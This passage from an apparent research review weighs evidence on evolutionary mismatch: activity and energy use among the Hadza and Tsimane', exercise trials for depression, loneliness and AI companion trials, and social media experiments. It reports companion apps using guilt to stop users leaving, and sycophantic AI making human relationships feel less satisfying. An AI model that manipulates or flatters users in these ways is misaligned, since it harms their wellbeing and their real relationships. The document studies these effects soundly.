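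Total resting time looks like a poor measure. Raichlen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who were sedentary for more than 9.5 hours a day had a higher risk of death, even after adjustment for exercise. The average Hadza adult in their own study was sedentary for longer than that. The link between sitting and early death may be real in industrial countries, where long sitting goes with office chairs and other habits. But an AI system that applied the same limit to the Hadza would warn people whose hearts appear to be in excellent condition.

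### Movement and calories

The Hadza and Tsimane' do differ from office workers in how much they move. Lea and colleagues give estimates of 944 minutes of moderate to vigorous activity a week for the Hadza and 924 for the Tsimane'. Using thigh sensors, Raichlen and colleagues recorded less, about 75 minutes a day for Hadza women and 102 for men, or roughly 530 and 710 minutes a week. They counted only time above 100 steps a minute, which would miss much of the digging for tubers. Even these lower figures are more than three times the 22 minutes a day that US guidelines recommend.

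*Cultural variation in running techniques among non-industrial societies* reports that Tsimane' women walk an average of 7.6 km a day and men 9.9 km. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues, 2012) reports 5.8 km for Hadza women and 11.4 km for Hadza men.

Despite being so active, the Hadza used no more energy per day than Americans and Europeans of the same body size and age. Pontzer and colleagues found this by giving 30 Hadza adults water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, then calculating each person's energy use from how quickly these left the body in urine over 11 days. Those who walked further didn't use significantly more energy than those who walked less. Pontzer and colleagues suggest that daily energy use may be an evolved trait that changes little with lifestyle.

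*Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 4,213 adults from 34 populations, from hunter-gatherers to people in the richest countries. After adjustment for body size, total energy use was about 6% lower in the most developed populations than in the least developed. Energy spent on activity did not fall significantly, and even the Tsimane' spent about as much on it as people in rich countries. Lower energy use could account for only about a tenth of the extra body fat that comes with economic development, so McGrosky and colleagues mostly blame diet.

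These findings are evidence against a common mismatch explanation of weight gain, that people no longer burn as many calories as their ancestors did. But the 2025 study's researchers told Duke University that their results were no reason to play down physical activity, and that diet and exercise have different effects. Exercise benefits the heart, for example, even in people who don't lose weight.

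A fitness app that measured calories burned would therefore record little difference between a Hadza hunter and an accountant of the same size, although the hunter walks 11 km a day and the accountant may hardly leave the office. Steps or minutes of brisk activity would show the difference clearly, though they would still miss some of it, as the low count for digging shows.

### Exercise and depression

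None of the work on energy or posture measures how people feel. The best evidence on that comes from trials of exercise as a treatment. Clegg, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Exercise for depression*, reviewed 73 randomised trials with at least 4,985 adults who had depression. The review is the latest from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

In 57 of the trials, researchers compared exercise with no treatment or a control activity. By the end, symptoms were 0.67 standard deviations lower in people who exercised (95% interval 0.52 to 0.82). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the exercise group had fewer symptoms than about 75% of the comparison group.

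That is probably an overestimate. Participants always know whether they are exercising, and many rated their own symptoms, so those who expected exercise to help may have reported more improvement. Researchers properly concealed which group the next participant would join in only 22 of the 73 trials, and only 23 trials had symptom assessors who did not know who had exercised. Clegg and colleagues found only seven trials, with 447 participants, that met both standards and also analysed everyone in their assigned group. In those, the effect was 0.46, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.88. The average exerciser would be doing better than about 68% of the comparison group, but the true figure could be anywhere between 52% and 81%.

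| Comparison | Trials | Participants | Reduction in symptoms (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise or a control, all trials | 57 | 2,189 | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| Exercise or a control, better trials only | 7 | 447 | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.88 |
| Exercise or a control, long-term follow-up | 9 | 405 | 0.53 | −0.06 to 1.11 |
| Exercise or psychological therapy | 10 | 414 | −0.03 | −0.23 to 0.16 |
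| Exercise or medication | 5 | 330 | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.33 |

Positive numbers in the table favour exercise. Exercise worked about as well as therapy or medication, but few trials made those comparisons. It is also unclear whether the benefits last, because the interval for long-term follow-up includes zero.

Some trials also measured quality of life, which covers more of wellbeing than depression does, and the results were inconsistent. In five small trials with 178 participants, Clegg and colleagues found an improvement of 0.57 standard deviations in physical quality of life, but rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

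The trials support counting movement in a wellbeing proxy more than any particular amount or kind of it. Cochrane found that no type of exercise was clearly best, though resistance training and mixed programmes seemed to work better than aerobic exercise alone. A daily step count, the easiest thing for a phone to record, would miss resistance training.

The trials are also weaker evidence for mismatch than they might seem, because a treatment can work without restoring anything that people have lost. Exercise does help with depression, as it should if modern people are depressed partly because they move too little. But antidepressants, which our ancestors never took, appear to help about as much. To support the mismatch explanation, researchers would need to show that inactivity contributes to depression, for instance by following healthy people whose jobs become more sedentary and comparing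 them with colleagues whose jobs don't change.

Everyone in these trials had depression when they started. Their improvement after exercising is therefore little evidence that the contented couch potato, who isn't depressed, would enjoy his life more if he exercised.

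## What do the findings on social isolation show, and can AI companions relieve it?

A few hours alone are enough to make people lonelier, and people who stay lonely tend to die earlier. It is much less clear whether loneliness is more common now than in ancestral environments. AI companions, which are chatbots designed for lasting emotional relationships, can relieve loneliness for a while, but trials lasting several weeks have had less encouraging results.

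### Loneliness as a warning

Yong and colleagues describe ancestral humans as nomads who lived in small groups of relatives. Many people now live in cities among hundreds of thousands of strangers, so some researchers regard loneliness as a mismatch.

The best-known account of why isolation hurts is the psychologist John Cacioppo's evolutionary theory of loneliness. Living in groups protected our ancestors from predators and hunger, so anyone who lost touch with the group was in danger. In this theory, loneliness is a warning that, like pain, pushes people to act, in this case by restoring their ties. According to *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness*, Cacioppo thought this response was useful in the short term but harmful if it persisted.

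*Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* reports an experiment in which hours of isolation made participants lonelier and increased their desire for company, while hours without food made them hungrier. Isolation did not make people hungry, and fasting did not make them lonely, so each produced its own specific urge. The effect of fasting on hunger was almost twice as large as the effect of isolation on loneliness.

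According to *All the Lonely People*, a review of research on loneliness and work, people who try to reconnect and fail may become alert to signs of rejection and expect others to dislike them. They may then withdraw or act defensively, which leaves them more isolated. *This too shall pass* gives an evolutionary reason for the withdrawal, which is that approaching other people could be dangerous for someone without allies.

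A theory that predicts both approach and withdrawal is hard to refute, as is Lim and colleagues' framework. If the theory is right, it gives designers another reason to distrust behaviour as a guide to wellbeing. A recommender system may wrongly classify someone who turns down invitations and spends every evening watching videos as a person who enjoys solitude.

Cacioppo's theory could also be true without any mismatch, because people may have been lonely just as often in the ancestral environment. A mismatch requires the further assumption that loneliness, as a warning, used to be brief. Perhaps a forager who felt left out could usually make peace within days because everyone they knew lived nearby, whereas someone who moves to a new city may not know anyone there. That is plausible, but the isolation experiment can't test it.

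### Is loneliness a modern problem?

Isolation, loneliness and living alone are different things. Isolation means having little contact with others, which an observer could count. Loneliness is distress at the gap between the relationships people have and the ones they want. Living alone means having no one else in the household. *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Guided and Unguided Internet-Based Self-help Intervention* points out that a person with many relationships can be lonely while someone with only a few good ones is not. How distressing people find time alone also depends on whether they feel they have a choice.

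*Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* puts the correlation between isolation and loneliness at 0.3 to 0.5. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in loneliness that isolation accounts for, which is only 9% to 25%. An AI assistant would therefore judge a user's loneliness poorly if it relied on counting their phone calls.

The mismatch claim is most plausible for living alone, which would have been hard for anyone who depended on a group for food and safety. It is weaker for loneliness, since Gurven and colleagues found that even in close-knit Tsimane' villages, some people lack support or are in conflict with relatives.

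Comparisons between countries don't clearly support the claim either. *Loneliness and Mental Health* reports that 10.5% to 43.5% of people in developed countries report some loneliness. Surveys suggest that about one in four people worldwide feel lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* gives the same figure for older adults in high-income countries. If modern living were the main cause of loneliness, rich countries would probably be well above the world average. These figures are too rough to rule that out, because the surveys cover different age groups and define loneliness differently.

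The same problem affects claims that loneliness has risen over time, which researchers dispute. Estimates from developed countries differ by a factor of four, so a change in the question or the sample could easily look like a large rise in loneliness. Loneliness has therefore not been shown to meet Lea and colleagues' first criterion for a mismatch, that the condition be more common or more severe in the novel environment.

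### Isolation and health

Loneliness may damage health, whatever its evolutionary history. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, cite a nearly 30% higher risk of death among chronically lonely people. If 10 in 100 people who aren't chronically lonely died within a few years, about 13 in 100 chronically lonely people of the same age would.

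*Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* repeats a common claim that isolation and loneliness are about as deadly as smoking. That looks like an exaggeration if the 30% figure is right, because smokers' death rate is typically at least twice that of people who have never smoked.

The higher death rate among lonely people doesn't show that loneliness causes death. Illness can isolate people by making it harder to leave home and see friends. Genes also influence how lonely people feel, and some of the same genes might affect health directly. Researchers can't randomly assign people to years of isolation, so the causal evidence is weaker than it is for sleep.

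Isolation and loneliness also seem to affect health in partly different ways, and a chatbot might remove loneliness without removing isolation. For example, a man who happily talks to a chatbot all day may still have nobody to notice if he has a stroke.

### Why companions appeal to people

De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that people become attached to AI companions through the same innate system that bonds infants to their parents. Companions respond, seem to empathise and don't judge. Unlike most friends, they are available at any hour. In a survey he cites, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all their human relationships.

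De Freitas's idea of a "hyper attachment" object resembles a supernormal stimulus, although he bases it on attachment theory rather than mismatch research. The resemblance has limits. In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier models lost some of their appeal over time. They also varied how strongly a model sought a relationship, on a scale from −1 to +1. People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, at about +0.5, while +1 put some of them off. A typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28, so developers who made their assistants friendlier until ratings stopped rising would end up near the setting that produces the most attachment.

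Lonely people are also valuable to a company that optimizes engagement. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, analysed about 3,200 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Conversations in which the user mentioned loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the others. A system trained only on conversation length would not be rewarded for making its users less lonely.

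### Short-term relief

The same team tested whether a companion relieves loneliness. They randomly assigned 601 people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, a chatbot posing as a human, another person or YouTube, or to do nothing. They excluded about half of the participants, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but report that the results held with these people included. According to De Freitas's later summary, talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Feeling heard mattered most in reducing loneliness.

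In a further study, participants used a companion every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, but the benefit did not build up across sessions. This pattern would fit a companion that relieves loneliness as a snack relieves hunger, but it would also fit a useful treatment that people have to keep taking.

### Trials that lasted weeks

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) followed 296 first-term university students for two weeks. Each day, some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Those who texted Sam were in a better mood afterwards, but by the end they were as lonely as the students who kept a journal.

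Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The researchers therefore suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. Another, simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the students who texted a person exchanged contact details with their partner. The pairs had also met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given the human partners an advantage over Sam. Few of the students were very lonely to begin with.

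Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger, four-week trial. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. These combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and free choice). Participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so both changes could have come from the season or the holidays.

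The differences between conditions were tiny. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels, and this result attracted the most concern. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these changes. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more because of the breakup.

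Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's behaviour, which makes their results easier to interpret. After a month, people who had used relationship-seeking models scored 0.04 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection than people who had used relationship-avoiding ones. The 95% interval ran from −0.02 to 0.10, so a large benefit or harm is unlikely. People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

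They also report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of dependency. That figure alone is weak evidence of dependency. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would show both changes even if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern.

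Some results are more favourable. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion became less lonely than students who were not, and felt more connected to their university. The comparison group received nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in a programme rather than from the companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a stricter three-week design in which the comparison group also had a daily activity. Participants who saw their Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their interactions with other people, but they were not randomly assigned to see it that way, so this perception may not have caused the difference.

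### Effects on human relationships

A companion could also change how people feel about their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked American adults to discuss personal problems with an AI model 12 times over three weeks. The researchers randomly gave some participants a version that agreed with whatever they said and others a neutral or challenging version. The study had 1,364 participants, including a group that used no AI.

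People who used the agreeable version of the AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 on a scale from 1 to 7) than people who used the neutral one (5.70). They spent as much time with other people as before, but they now felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard people hold their friends to. The researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, and they chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, where flattery is most likely to matter. In a separate study, 55% of participants chose the agreeable version over the other two.

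The newest trial suggests that even using AI for work may reduce human contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked their access to more than thirty of them. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT more often for productivity than for anything else. Compared with the one-day group, those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person (by 0.18). Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

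An effect of 0.10 means that the average person in the two-week group was less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing. They made separate predictions about loneliness and mood but did not correct for testing both. A simple correction would raise the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056, just above the usual threshold. Participants also knew that they had given up AI and may have made a special effort to see people.

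Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16. But 76% of the two-week group answered that survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so the later figure is less reliable.

Studies that follow people for longer give mixed results. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found only the reverse effect, with feeling disconnected predicting later chatbot use.

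Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. This indirect link between chatbot use and wellbeing is weak, at only about 0.02 standard deviations lower wellbeing for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. Zhang and colleagues measured time with people and final wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first.

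### A substitute for people, or help for those without them?

If loneliness is a signal that pushes people to restore their ties, a companion could relieve the loneliness without restoring the ties, leaving the user with less reason to call a friend. Consistent with this, one of Ibrahim and colleagues' shorter experiments found that people who had a single conversation with the agreeable AI felt less need to discuss their problem further than people who had used the neutral version. De Freitas adds that companions can also make users feel responsible for them. In an audit he cites, all five major companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users tried to leave. A lonely person could therefore give a chatbot care that might otherwise have gone to a friend.

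The other reading is that relieving loneliness is a plain benefit for people who have nobody to call. A housebound widow whose friends have died can't restore those ties, so her loneliness may be a warning she can't act on. Relieving it would then be like relieving chronic pain that no longer signals an injury. In one survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, also thinks companions might be valuable for isolated older people.

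According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with few social contacts who seek emotional support from AI companions report lower wellbeing. But they may turn to a companion because they are already in distress, so the finding doesn't show that the companion lowered their wellbeing.

Asking users whether they feel less lonely after a conversation can't decide between the two readings, because both predict that they will. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that self-reported loneliness misses lost contact and fading social skills, which could hurt people later even if they feel fine now. Several other outcomes would be more informative:

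| Outcome | If the companion replaces people | If it helps people who lack company |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness just after a conversation | Falls | Falls |
| Loneliness months later | Returns or gets worse | Stays lower |
| Time spent with others | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Attempts to contact friends or meet new people | Become rarer | Continue or increase |
| Ease and satisfaction in dealing with people | Declines | Stays the same or improves |

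Researchers could measure these outcomes in a trial that randomly assigns isolated older adults to a companion, a weekly call from a volunteer or no extra company. They would need to follow everyone for at least several months and, with participants' consent, keep measuring after the companion was removed. They should also record at the start whom each person could realistically see. A drop in time spent with others would be a warning sign for a student in a hall of residence. For a widow who already sees nobody, the better test is whether she is still less lonely months later.

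## Does novelty-driven media lower wellbeing by exploiting evolved responses?

People who leave Facebook or Instagram for several weeks feel slightly better on average, and people who block the internet on their phones seem to improve more. It is much less clear that evolved responses are the reason. Most trials compare using a platform with leaving it, so they don't isolate the cues that a mismatch explanation depends on.

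### Supernormal stimuli

In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen used dummies to find out which features of an object animals respond to. A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. Tinbergen offered chicks a thin red rod with white bands, and they pecked at it more than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Wading birds called oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. The rod and the egg were supernormal stimuli, like the solar panels that attract aquatic insects.

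Such stimuli also occur in nature. Li and colleagues give the example of cuckoo chicks, which beg so loudly that the birds raising them feed them ahead of their own young. Li and colleagues call this a "hijacked" mismatch, because the animal prefers the new stimulus to the one its response evolved for. In a "forced" mismatch, such as growing up with too little daylight, the individual has no such preference. A video feed would be a hijacked mismatch, since people choose to open it.

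Tinbergen could identify the cue because he changed one feature at a time, such as the size of an egg. A feed combines many features, including novelty, faces, arguments and follower counts, so it is harder to tell which one people respond to. His experiments also measured what the birds preferred, not what harmed them. Li and colleagues define mismatch loosely enough that researchers can establish one by showing that a trait's inputs have changed, without evidence of lower fitness or wellbeing. A feed could therefore be a supernormal stimulus without doing harm, and it could also do harm for other reasons.

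### Four explanations of why feeds attract people

One explanation is that people evolved to seek new information. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, suggest that information, entertainment and social contact were once scarce, so people may struggle to control themselves when all three are always within reach. A related idea is variable reward. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that animals kept pressing a lever or pecking a key longest when food arrived unpredictably. Feeds could keep people scrolling in the same way, because the next video may be dull or delightful.

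The argument moves from lever to feed by analogy. In people, researchers have mostly measured the effects of whole apps. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* reports that heavy TikTok users spent 221 more minutes a week on their screens after they adopted the app, with the largest increases late at night. Light users showed no effect, but the researchers classified users as heavy or light by how much they used TikTok after adopting it, so some difference in screen time was to be expected. *Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse* lists rapid novelty, personalisation and endless scrolling as worrying features of these apps, but estimates the effect of the platforms as a whole. Neither result shows how much novelty contributes to the effects measured.

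In a field experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, researchers paid some participants to switch off personalisation for four weeks. According to *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), these participants used the app less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. Personalisation therefore seems to be part of the app's attraction, but it gives people more of what they already like, so the experiment isn't clear evidence that they are drawn to novelty.

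A different explanation is that people pay attention to threats. Psychologists have found that negative information attracts more attention than positive information and that people believe it more readily. Lerman attributes this to the fact that ignoring danger could be catastrophic. Some evidence suggests that feeds also amplify hostile material. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study of the social network Bluesky, led by William Brady, that covered the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and made users worse at perceiving social norms, which fits the earlier audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues. Explaining these results as a response to threats relies on an analogy between an insulting post and a physical danger, but someone can enjoy being angry at a politician without feeling threatened.

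Feeds also let people compare themselves with far more rivals than anyone in a small group would have met, and those rivals post their best photographs. Li and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which people looked at ten pictures of attractive women's faces. Afterward, men were less committed to their long-term partners, and women rated themselves as less desirable. These effects followed brief exposure to pictures of strangers, so the experiments don't show what years of using a feed would do.

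Chang and Durante (2022) argue in *Why consumers have everything but happiness* that our ancestors had contact with only about 50 to 100 people in their lives, and that the brain still treats everyone we encounter, including people on social media, as someone we must impress. They think this has made social anxiety more common. Most of their case is an analogy between losing an ally in a small group and being ignored by a stranger online. Commuters in large cities pass thousands of strangers a week and don't try to impress most of them, so the number of people someone sees can't be the whole explanation.

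Prestige bias, the tendency to watch and copy successful people, has the least direct support. Lerman argues that feeds exploit it but does not measure it. The nearest experiment Lerman discusses is MusicLab, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists. When the website ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs became far more popular than the rest, and different songs became popular in groups that had started out identical. People clearly followed the crowd, but the most downloaded songs were also at the top of the page, where they were easiest to find. Researchers would need to change the download counts without changing the order to separate the two effects. Even then, the experiment would only test how people choose popular songs, which is different from envying a celebrity.

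### What happens when people leave?

In a trial published in 2020, economists had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026). Two of those economists later helped lead a much larger trial with Meta, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for the first week only. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

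Leaving Facebook improved these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move an average user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and is 22% as large as the average effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy (0.27). The Instagram effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for also testing many political outcomes. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) concluded that the study had found little evidence of harm and noted that eight of the researchers worked for Meta. However, under the partnership's terms, the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

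The trial may understate the harm of feeds. Data from participants' phones show that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of theirs on other apps. The trial therefore compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube and other apps. If all feeds exploited the same evolved responses, swapping one for another would do little good, however harmful feeds were.

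Some subgroup results fit the idea that social comparison does harm. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group. But Allcott and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. If the harm grew steadily with exposure, heavier users should have benefited more than lighter ones, but any difference was not significant. The 2020 trial found greater benefits for people who felt worse to begin with, perhaps because they were more vulnerable to unfavourable comparisons, but the larger trial did not replicate this difference.

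Castelo and colleagues asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to block all mobile internet on their phones for two weeks. A randomly chosen half started two weeks after the others. Participants could still call, text and go online from a laptop. In the group that started first, average phone use fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day, and wellbeing, which combined life satisfaction and mood on a seven-point scale, rose from 4.65 to 5.05. In the group still waiting to start, wellbeing rose only from 4.45 to 4.54.

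The researchers report an effect of 0.46, but they divided the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes. Allcott and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, which is usually larger. Castelo and colleagues' averages and standard errors imply that scores had a standard deviation of about 1.16, so an estimate closer to the Facebook figures is:

[(5.05 − 4.65) − (4.54 − 4.45)] / 1.16 = 0.31 / 1.16 ≈ 0.27

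That is still three times the effect in the 2020 trial, and it is an average over everyone who answered the surveys, although only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. But 83% of participants were keen to use their phones less, and all of them knew the study was about phones and wellbeing, so expectations could account for some of the improvement. The same problem affects the researchers' claim that the block reduced depression more than antidepressants do, because drug trials usually subtract the effect of a placebo and an internet block has no placebo equivalent. Participants also did better on a test of sustained attention, which is less open to wishful thinking than survey answers are.

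Restricting media use more doesn't always improve wellbeing more. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a trial in which some Germans gave up their phones for a week while others cut their use by an hour a day. Both groups improved, but four months later the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only cut down. In the Douyin experiment, people who stopped using the app for four weeks had worse mental health afterward, which surprised the researchers. This result suggests that some people lose something they value when they leave a short-video app.

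### Changing the feed instead

An experiment that changes the feed while people keep using it is closer to Tinbergen's method. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, using a browser extension, over six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from reliable sources. Hostility between supporters of different parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations, but wellbeing did not change, and users reported slightly fewer good experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones. The designers were also trying to reduce polarisation and inform people, and did not set out to remove supernormal cues.

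Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested one kind of content more directly. For six weeks, their extension hid toxic (rude or disrespectful) posts and comments from some of 664 users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression increased by 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.25), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. If hostile posts harm people by triggering an evolved alarm, hiding them should have reduced symptoms. Hiding a similar number of randomly chosen harmless posts had no effect, so seeing fewer posts doesn't by itself explain the increase.

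People who no longer saw toxic posts also became lonelier, by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts by peers and fewer by celebrities and organisations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think hiding a friend's angry post also hides what the friend cares about. Participants also rated themselves less favourably compared with other people. Comparison on social media can make people envious, but apparently it can also flatter them, perhaps because they see others behaving badly.

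This is one fairly small trial with an unexpected result. Stray and colleagues tested five rankings, one of which moved toxic posts down, and found no effect on wellbeing when they combined all five. But moving a post down is a milder change than hiding it, and combining the rankings could conceal an effect of one of them. So far, there is little evidence that hostile content is what makes social media bad for its readers.

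### Facebook's arrival on campus

Facebook spread from college to college after its launch in 2004. The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this staggered roll-out as a natural experiment, comparing changes in students' mental health at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. According to Allcott and colleagues, Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

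This study measures what happens when a whole community joins a platform, which trials of leaving one cannot measure. It also counts somewhat against explanations based on novelty, because Facebook had no news feed at the time. Students visited one another's profiles rather than scrolling through an endless stream of posts chosen by an algorithm. If the early site harmed them, the likelier causes are comparison with classmates, which Braghieri and colleagues propose, or changes in campus social life. Classmates are also a much smaller and more familiar group than the millions of strangers on a modern platform.

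### Small effects and the dispute over teenagers

Sceptics think these effects are too small to explain much. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* cites a 2019 study of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents, in which digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, about as much as eating potatoes did. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.06. Even if technology use caused the whole association, a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would score only about 0.06 standard deviations below average on wellbeing.

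Correlations are a poor guide here. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data and compared the estimates with their trial results. The estimates were biased in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. The same objection applies to alarming correlations. A 2025 meta-analysis of 71 studies linked short videos to poor attention, among other problems, and received a lot of press coverage. But Reason (2025) noted that the finding on attention and other cognitive traits came from only 14 of the studies, all conducted in China.

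Pooling experiments hasn't settled whether social media lowers wellbeing. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Allcott and colleagues combined the seven earlier trials in which people left social media for at least a week, and found an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations. The result depends on which experiments are included, and very short trials may hide a benefit because people who give up an app for only a day or two may mostly be missing it.

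The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is the best-known critic of social media. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is not a reasonably safe product for young people. They draw on seven kinds of evidence, including surveys of teenagers and their parents, companies' internal documents, trials and natural experiments. As Platformer points out, whether a product is safe is a separate question from whether it has a measurable effect on the whole population. If three in every 100 users lost two standard deviations of wellbeing and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by only 0.06 standard deviations, but most people would regard the product as dangerous.

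Felton (2026) gives another reply to the sceptics in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. Those who blame social media for the decline in American teenagers' mental health since 2012 are making a claim about what happened when nearly all teenagers joined and stayed for years. In most trials, adults leave for a few weeks while their friends keep using it. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep the habit long after she deletes the app. Other people's use may also affect her. Friends can show her posts on their phones, pass on their low moods or make plans in a group chat she isn't in, and her school may assume that everyone is online.

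As an invented example, suppose a pupil loses 0.05 standard deviations of wellbeing from her own use of an app and another 0.30 from her classmates' use of it. A trial that took only her off the app would measure a benefit of 0.05, while one that took her whole school off it would measure 0.35. Felton therefore recommends randomising whole groups, such as schools, and compares the problem to testing a vaccine, where one person's risk depends on how many others are vaccinated.

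The argument is sound, but it only removes an objection. Small trials can't rule out a large effect on a generation, but they aren't evidence of one either. Felton accepts this and names economic conditions as another plausible cause of the decline. The roll-out study provides some evidence about scale because whole campuses joined at about the same time. Its estimate of 0.085 is no larger than the benefit of leaving individually in the 2020 trial, although early Facebook was a far smaller part of students' lives than social media is now.

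### Other causes that would look the same

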